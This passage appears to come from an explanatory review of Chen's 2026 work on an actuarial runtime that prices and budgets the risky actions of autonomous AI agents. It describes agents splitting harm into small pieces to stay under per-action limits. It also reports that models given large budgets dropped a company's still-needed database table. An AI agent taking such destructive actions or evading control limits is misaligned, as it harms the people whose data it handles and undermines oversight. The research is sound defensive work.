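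Chen takes an approach closer to an impact measure, with a price for each action and a budget to pay it from. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, compares the action with a safe default, much as an impact measure uses a baseline:

price = risk(loss if the agent acts) − risk(loss under the safe default).

For dropping a table, the safe default is to record the proposal without carrying it out. Chen's main example of a risk function is

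risk(L) = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γL)),

where L is the loss and a higher γ gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, and the safe default causes none. The average loss is $10, but with γ = 0.005 the price is about $181. This suits damage that is rare and severe, although the software still has to estimate the 1%.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) also deals with harm that an agent divides into small pieces. It charges 675 units for a $500 refund, but ten $50 coupons were originally free because each was below a limit. The solution is to price the running total E at 1.5 × (E − 50) once it exceeds $50, and to charge each action for the increase. The first coupon is then free and the other nine cost 75 units each, for the same total of 675. A similar charge based on the number of reads in the past minute would catch the thousand cheap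 reads.

In a test on a real PostgreSQL database, three models worked on two clean-up tasks in which they might drop a table or delete rows that the company still needed. With a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused any loss, because the damaging actions cost more than 5,000 units each. With 6,500 units, both OpenAI models dropped the table in all five runs, and DeepSeek V3.1 dropped it in two. The test shows that the software enforces its prices, but not that the prices predict damage, because Chen had set the losses in advance.

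Chen gives every read a price of zero and proposes a separate read budget, mainly to protect privacy. The noon join would therefore have a price of zero. The pricing formula could assign it a higher price if the loss included delays to customers, but the software would then need an estimate of the query's running time and the database's current load.
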